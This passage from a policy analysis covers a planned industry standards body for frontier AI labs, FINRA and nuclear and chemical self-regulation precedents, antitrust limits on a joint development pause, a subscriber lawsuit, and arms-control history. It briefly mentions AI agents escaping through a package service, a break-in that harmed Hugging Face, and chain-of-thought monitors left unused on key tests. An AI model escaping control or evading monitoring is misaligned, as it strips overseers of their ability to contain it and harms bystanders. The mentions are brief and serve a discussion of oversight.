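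That version stalled, and the labs went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in mid-September that the three companies had been discussing a body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

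The most detailed public summary of that report is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- accrediting independent auditors

The last two would fill obvious gaps. Nobody checks most of the labs' earlier promises, and several are too vague to check. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but no recognised body certifies that an auditor is competent to inspect a frontier lab. If SAFA starts in 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can accredit any.

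The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how companies would join, or how SAFA would divide its work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers either, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The group had discussed possible leaders from both American parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. Christiano has rare expertise, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would have to stand aside whenever SAFA judged OpenAI. Few people understand frontier models well and have no ties to a frontier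 lab, so SAFA will face similar conflicts of interest with many of its appointments.

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies had publicly confirmed that SAFA had started work, and no charter or list of members had been published. Everything known about its design comes from unnamed people describing an unfinished plan.

SAFA would not have to write its technical standards from scratch. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists what a report on a frontier model should disclose, including which system the evaluators tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its full ability, and how they validated the results. These details would let one lab judge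 whether another's test was as hard as its own. Appia's specifications could give auditors a common method, but somebody else would have to decide which result should stop a lab.

### Stockbrokers, nuclear plants and chemical companies

Other industries have tried self-regulation under different conditions, with very different results.

| | Who has to join | Who inspects | What the public sees | What a bad result costs | Government role |
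|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | FINRA's staff | Brokers' disciplinary records | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Every US nuclear operator belongs; their insurer expects it | The institute's staff and engineers from other plants | Very little | Embarrassment before peers and higher premiums | The nuclear regulator can shut a plant |
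| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Members of the main US chemical trade association | Nobody; companies assessed themselves | No results for individual companies | Almost nothing | None within the programme |
| SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None |

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It licenses brokers, writes and enforces rules for them, and monitors the market for manipulation. A broker can't simply leave if it dislikes a rule, because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. No such law would require a lab to belong to SAFA.

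Even with that power, FINRA has often looked lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to spend what compliance requires. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consulting firm that examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". SLCG identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding fault, and it used only public information. But a body funded by its members has a reason to avoid fights with them, and SAFA would have the same reason, with no SEC overseeing it.

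The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging case. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year American operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, spend a week or two at each plant roughly every other year and give it a grade. The institute announces the grades to the companies' chief executives as a group, so they all hear how each plant compares. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

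Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that an accident at any plant could close them all. American law also gives them a financial reason to care about safety at other plants. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every reactor must contribute.

Peer pressure still sometimes needed the backing of a regulator with the power to close a plant. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and top executives soon left.

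The nuclear operators also had less to lose by letting each other's staff inspect their plants, because most were regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. An engineer from one AI lab who spent two weeks inside another could take home ideas worth billions of dollars. SAFA could copy the grades, the insurance and the meeting of chief executives, but it would need inspectors who don't work for a rival.

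### What happened under Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme is the closest match to SAFA as planned and has the most worrying record. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. Members had to commit to the codes but assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

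In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, using the government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what King and Lenox expected. This is probably because poor performers could enjoy the programme's reputation without paying for improvements, since nobody punished them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each member was tempted to exploit the others, in this case by relying on the industry's good name.

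King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways that slowed their progress. Their comparison would also miss any improvement that members inspired among non-members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used different methods in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and reached a similar conclusion. They estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants of non-members.

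The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours. A weak industry body can help companies do what already benefits them, for instance by spreading good practice. Similarly, SAFA could probably get labs to share methods for keeping their own services running. It would have more trouble getting them to delay a profitable model to protect outsiders from the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered.

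The association tightened the programme in the 2000s. It required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and to publish some figures on their performance. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether these changes reduced emissions. The certificate confirms that a company has procedures to find and correct its problems, but a company with good procedures can still have high emissions. Similarly, an auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in July 2026 would have passed the company, although it wasn't running them on the tests that mattered.

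### Members, money and votes

SAFA can't force anyone to join, so it has to make membership worthwhile. Hassabis thinks the title of "frontier lab" would carry prestige. That would probably help a little, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that prestige mostly attracts companies that want to improve their image. Large customers could do more by refusing to buy from labs without a current audit, and insurers could charge those labs more. Members should also have to give long notice before leaving, perhaps a year, so that a lab can't quit to avoid a test it expects to fail.

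If three labs each paid a third of the budget, any of them could put a third of the staff's salaries at risk by threatening to leave. Fees fixed several years ahead by a formula, such as a share of each lab's spending on computing, would weaken that threat. SAFA should also rent its own computing, because a lab that donated the machines could delay an unwelcome test by saying they were busy.

A majority of independent directors does not fully protect the standards from the labs' influence. Suppose a board has twelve members, seven independent and five from the labs. If changing a standard takes eight votes, a two-thirds majority, the five lab members can block any change by voting together. The independent directors are also less independent if the labs choose them and decide whether to reappoint them. An outside panel could appoint them for a single long term, and the board could decide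 safety questions by simple majority.

### Testing and the division of work with CAISI

The labs have three possible testers, each with a different weakness. SAFA's own staff would apply one method to every lab, but SAFA would have to build a large technical organisation from scratch. Private auditors already exist, but a lab that pays its auditor can look for a more lenient one. CAISI is a government body with no commercial interest in the result, but some members of SAFA's working group doubt that it has enough resources for increasingly complex tests.

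CAISI has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. According to Kahn, the Trump administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. An agreement that relied entirely on CAISI could lose its tester in a dispute inside the government.

CAISI and the national laboratories could sensibly keep the tests that need secret knowledge, such as those of whether a model helps design a nuclear weapon. SAFA would write the remaining tests, accredit auditors, assign one to each lab and pay the auditors from the common fund. Labs could not then choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the lab. Embedded evaluators could work under the same arrangement.

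SAFA's auditors would need the same access as embedded evaluators, with an updated list of the lab's internal models every month. SAFA would also need to choose the dates of some inspections itself.

Government officials seem open to sharing the work. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. The idea was under discussion, and the administration had not announced such a system. If auditors reported only to a company's own board, rivals would not learn whether the company had kept its side of an agreement, so the auditors would have to report to SAFA too.

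### Publication and penalties

INPO keeps its grades secret so that engineers will speak frankly, and this works partly because an insurer and a regulator can act on its findings. SAFA would have no insurer or regulator to do this, so it should publish more. It could release each lab's overall result and any missed deadline within days, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Reports of near misses could stay confidential for longer if the lab filed them promptly.

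Penalties are harder to arrange without a government. Suppose a lab would gain $300 million by skipping a required test, and SAFA would discover one such breach in three. The fine would have to exceed $900 million for cheating to lose money on average. A private body can collect such a sum only if the lab has agreed to it beforehand. Each member could pay a large deposit to an independent trustee, which would hand over the money if a tribunal found a breach. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to nine in ten, a deposit of about $335 million would be enough, so better audits would also make joining cheaper.

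Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty because an expelled broker loses its business. But a lab expelled from SAFA could keep training and selling models, and would no longer be bound by SAFA's rules. Even FINRA can't always expel a firm on its own authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision, because the court was concerned about a private body having the last word on whether a company may do business. SAFA could start with deposits and publicity, but to keep an unsafe model off the market it would almost certainly need a statute and a government agency to hear appeals.

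### The charge of cartel and capture

Some critics think an industry body would be too soft on its members, while others fear that the members would use it against their competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In remarks quoted by CNA, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, according to BetaKit, which gives him some credibility on this point.

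David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic replied that it had supported a California law that spares small companies the main burdens. In July 2026 Sacks nevertheless said that Hassabis's plan had merit, and that a self-regulatory body would be better than direct government regulation. He was evidently more concerned about state power than about the largest labs writing rules together.

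The economics support part of Gomez's charge. If testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $200 million pays 10%. Hassabis answers that smaller developers would be exempt until their models reached the frontier. That exemption would protect most start-ups, but a successful one would have to pay the full cost just as it began to threaten the business of the companies that had designed the tests. SAFA could avoid this by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

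The choice of rules matters more than the cost of testing. A strict rule on using new models for internal research would fall mainly on the three founders, since they have the strongest internal models. A ban on releasing the weights of a frontier model would fall mainly on their open-weight competitors. Either rule might be justified, but if SAFA adopted only rules that mainly burdened competitors, Gomez would have been right. Competitors and open-weight developers should therefore have seats on the board, and SAFA should publish the evidence for each rule and let companies appeal to someone outside the industry. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first assessments. This spares them the burden at first but could leave them without a voice while the founders write standards that may later apply to them. Competition law may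 also limit what the founders can agree among themselves.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a simpler complaint, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another institution. This would apply to SAFA if it repeated the Forum's work, and less so if it published an audit that one of its founders had failed.

Meta and Nvidia oppose new rules more generally. Their chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, both spoke publicly against further AI regulation, and 李 attributes the collapse of the White House plan to their opposition. Stan says only that the draft order lacked support inside the administration, which is consistent with 李's account. In September Huang called the labs' warnings "irresponsible" and suggested that they were part of a coordinated campaign. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models,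 so a slowdown would hurt its sales, and stricter entry conditions might help the labs, but these interests don't show whether the danger is real.

Huang's position that each company is responsible for safe deployment doesn't cover accidents during testing. But he and Zuckerberg accept some outside checks, since Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House accord. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the signatories also agreed that an independent committee of each company's board would review compliance, aiming to meet by the end of January 2027. If the government asked the accord's auditors to use SAFA's standards, Meta and Nvidia would face the same inspections as the founders without joining.

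## Keeping the agreement within competition law

A rule that stops every lab when one of them fails a test would reassure each lab that its rivals will hold back too. This clause would do the most to slow a race, but it would also be the hardest to defend in court. Such promises are highly suspect under American competition law, because customers usually gain when competitors can't rely on each other to hold back.

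### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, since nearly every contract restrains somebody. Section 1 doesn't cover a company that acts alone, so a lab that decides by itself to postpone a training run takes no risk under it. But even an unwritten, nonbinding understanding between competitors counts as an agreement, so labs couldn't escape the law by calling a pact voluntary.

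Courts judge restraints in two main ways. They condemn some outright, or "per se", without asking about the agreement's effects or purpose. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Defendants win most rule of reason cases, but they rarely win a per se case once the plaintiff proves that they made the agreement.

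Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as a pure limit on output. An AI lab's output could include how fast its models improve as well as how many it sells. The labs' best reply is that courts condemn outright only restraints they know well, and no court has judged a pause that follows a failed safety test. That argument might work for a pause that ends when a lab has fixed a specified fault, but it would be less likely to work for a general promise to develop AI more slowly.

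Shared test methods carry much less legal risk than an agreed release date, because each lab still decides how fast to work and when to sell. Customers may even benefit if common tests let them compare models. But if the labs agree on a release date, a customer who wants a better model sooner can't get it from any of them.

Breaching competition law, even by mistake, could be expensive for the labs. Private plaintiffs who win under the Sherman Act receive three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole sum. If a court found that a six-month slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each, their losses would be $300 million and the award $900 million. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it normally reserves them for conduct such as secret price fixing.

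### Safety as a defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The justices reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant can't argue that competition is harmful. They added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

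The argument for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since it also holds that competition leads to hasty work that endangers the public. Good intentions do not help much either. In a 1990 case, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new appointments until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court condemned the boycott outright, even assuming that higher fees had improved their clients' defence.

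*Professional Engineers* still allows rules that make competition work better. Safety can count as a form of quality, so if businesses hesitate to buy AI agents because they can't tell which are safe, a common standard could increase sales and make labs compete on safety. This defence is weaker when the danger falls on outsiders. Hugging Face was a bystander harmed by the July break-in, and a customer may want a more capable model despite the risk to others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, quotes one expert who thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably stops courts from weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit. This reading would exclude much of the labs' defence, because protecting outsiders is one of the main reasons for pacing.

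A case with closer facts was settled before trial. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the companies promised to stop any such restraint. A judge might well care that the car makers allegedly delayed equipment that would protect the public, whereas an AI pause would delay products that might endanger it. But the department treated an agreement about the pace of research as a restraint of trade, even though it did not accuse the companies of fixing prices.

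### Which clauses carry the most risk

No court has ruled on these clauses for AI, so the ranking is an estimate based on how closely each clause resembles conduct that courts or agencies have dealt with before.

| Clause | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing security flaws, attacks and incidents | Lower | Technical facts help each lab defend itself and reveal little about its business plans |
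| Common test methods and joint safety research | Lower | Each lab decides what to do about the results |
| Common minimum safeguards | Middle | They can improve quality but may burden smaller competitors |
| Joint release criteria | Middle | A lab can release once it meets them, but criteria that nobody can meet amount to a ban |
| Exchanging training schedules or unreleased results | Higher | Each lab learns how far it can slow down without losing ground |
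| Jointly refusing to supply developers who reject the standard | Higher | It is a boycott |
| An agreed pause, or a ceiling on capability or compute | Higher | It limits what any customer can buy |

A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, makes a similar distinction. It compares sharing information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity cooperation. It considers discussions of capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the limit of what the law lets competitors do.

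Which group a clause belongs to can depend on its wording. Suppose the labs agree that a model may go on sale once its safeguards stop at least 39 of 40 attacks. A lab that does better safety work can release sooner, so the labs still compete. If they agreed instead that nobody would release before March, better safety work would not let a lab release any earlier than that.

The procedure for choosing a standard also matters. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic alternative, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies had no antitrust immunity for this campaign, even though many governments adopted the association's code as law. The justices accepted that private safety standards can help competition if the procedure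 keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Board seats and a right of appeal for competitors would therefore also make SAFA easier to defend in court.

Competition law is another reason to keep labs' plans from each other, because labs that saw nobody was about to overtake them might all compete less. It would therefore be safer, both legally and when labs are racing, for SAFA's auditors to see each lab's schedules and unreleased results but tell the other labs only whether it has complied.

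The agreed pause is harder to make lawful. SAFA could announce that a model had failed and leave each lab to decide whether to stop. This would be much safer legally, but no lab would know in advance that its rivals would stop too. A lab might try to reassure its rivals by declaring publicly that it will pause if they do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has acted against public offers before. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, explained on a call with investors how a price war could end if the company's only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A lab's offer to pause for public safety is very different from a plan to raise prices, but making an offer publicly does not make it lawful.

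### The protections and their limits

Competitors may jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court has protected such petitions since 1961, so the labs can campaign together for a mandatory slowdown with little risk. They need other protection for anything they agree to do themselves.

**Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. That would reduce the award in the earlier example from $900 million to $300 million. Joint work on alignment or monitoring tools would fit the Act well, but the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a pause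 would.

Since 2004 the Act has also covered open, balanced standards bodies that offer an appeals process, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part. SAFA might therefore qualify while its three founders remained liable for triple damages.

**Business reviews.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The reply, called a business review letter, gives the department's current intentions, which can change. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though a judge may find the letter persuasive. One of the Chamber's experts asked for prompt replies, since reviews can take months. The agencies can work faster, and in 2020 they promised to answer proposals for dealing with the Covid pandemic within seven days.

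In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical information, such as attack signatures and ways to block attacks, and excluded prices, output and strategic plans. A warning that agents had escaped through a package service would fit that description fairly easily, but a lab's plan to delay its next training run would not. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted companies that exchange such technical information from antitrust law. The exemption had an expiry date and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it.

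**A government order.** Labs that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. This would be fairly safe if the law required it, but risky if labs agreed to it privately. Informal approval from officials would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price claimed that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Labs likewise could not rely on the voluntary White House accord to justify slowing down together.

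The Defense Production Act offers an option between a government order and informal approval. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less restrictive of competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a limit on AI development. The president would also have to support the attempt, and Donald Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

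Congress could pass a new exemption protecting a joint pause from federal, state and private antitrust lawsuits. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted it to. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and another feared that technology would soon make the rules obsolete. Both objections are weaker against a short-lived exemption that covers only pauses approved by a public agency. The experts preferred guidance from the agencies, but guidance could not stop a private lawsuit.

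Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about research, testing and warnings, but the labs have much less room to agree on a joint pause.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Lehane then said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the companies needed no waiver to talk about it (The Indian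 Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because labs can talk about tests and incidents under existing law, while a promise to limit the pace of development may well need a waiver. The industry now seems to be asking for much more than permission to talk. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

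Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, had already objected. Speaking for himself at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they were asking for barriers to new competitors. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases as a sign of a healthy market. A slowdown would make those releases less frequent.

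Officials who had served under President Biden were no keener on an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws dealt with dangerous or defective products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI firms did not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it.

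Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was the most encouraging. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked for one.

These officials mostly addressed the easier question of whether labs may cooperate on safety. None explained how competitors could lawfully promise to pause together. Kanter's first point is also doubtful if racing puts a careful lab at a disadvantage. The labs could get a clearer answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review of a draft pause clause, including its trigger and end condition. An unfavourable reply would at least show Congress exactly what an exemption would need to cover.

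### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, giving subscribers less for their money. They seek triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

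Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' same-day replies as acceptance. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

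The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding privately that competition is too dangerous. This objection follows *Professional Engineers* closely and is the best part of their case. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

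Proving an agreement will be harder. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. The weeks of talks between three of the companies help the plaintiffs. But a company can publicly endorse a slower pace without promising to adopt one, and the talks may have covered only tests and standards. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to their own accidents to explain their pauses. The labs did not match each other's delays, which is bad for pacing but would help their defence.

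The plaintiffs must also show that they suffered a loss. They sued six days after the essay, before any slowdown could have had much effect on a subscription. To calculate damages, they would need to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement, which no one can observe.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint lawsuit and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the case. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies had an agreement or whether it would have been illegal, and as of early December, no decision on either question is known.

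The labs also face a lawsuit for moving too fast. On 12 November four non-profit groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the court ordered all five to stop, they would not need an agreement among themselves to do so.

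### The European rule

American permission would not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on "technical development". It applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

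The treaty allows an exception for an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Labs could argue that safer AI is a form of technical progress. They would still have to show that nothing milder than a joint pause would work, and that enough competition would remain if all the leading developers paused.

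The European Commission has already punished an agreement to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. But the Commission accepted the companies' common design for the filler neck of the tank that held the cleaning fluid, and their joint work on dosing software. AI labs could expect similar tolerance for shared test formats and monitoring tools, but much less for an agreement not to build better models.

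## What arms-control treaties limited, and why some held

Rival states have been making agreements to limit their weapons for more than a century, and competition law does not prevent them from doing so. But no court or police force can make a great power comply, so these treaties have depended on how much the parties could see of each other's weapons and what each would lose if the limits collapsed.

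### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. National governments would still be allowed to use atomic energy under licence for harmless purposes, such as medical research.

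The idea of ownership came from an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its members thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. If no one but the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Baruch wanted violators punished without a veto in the Security Council. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only at the last stage, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before settling the controls.

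Each order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their main military advantage before they could check whether anyone else was secretly building bombs. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped it. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

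### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building any new capital ships for ten years.

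The treaty had no inspections. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship "from one source or another" before long. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals would have time to respond. Spies could miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but the Admiralty didn't think that mattered much.

The navies began competing in ships that the treaty limited less strictly. It restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built many of that size. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but France and Italy did not accept those caps. Many Japanese naval officers resented their country's lower ratio. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at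 the end of 1936.

Under the treaties, states spent less on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued, according to Coe and Vaynman. That is a fair measure of success for treaties about large warships, though people often call them a failure because they prevented neither an arms race nor a war.

### The Threshold Test Ban

The 1963 test ban moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976.

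Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. Seismologists use a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock at the test site. The Americans knew their test site in Nevada best, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on colder rock that carries waves better, so the same explosion registers as larger at distant stations. If an analyst's correction for this difference is too small by 0.2 units of magnitude, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at 277 kilotons.

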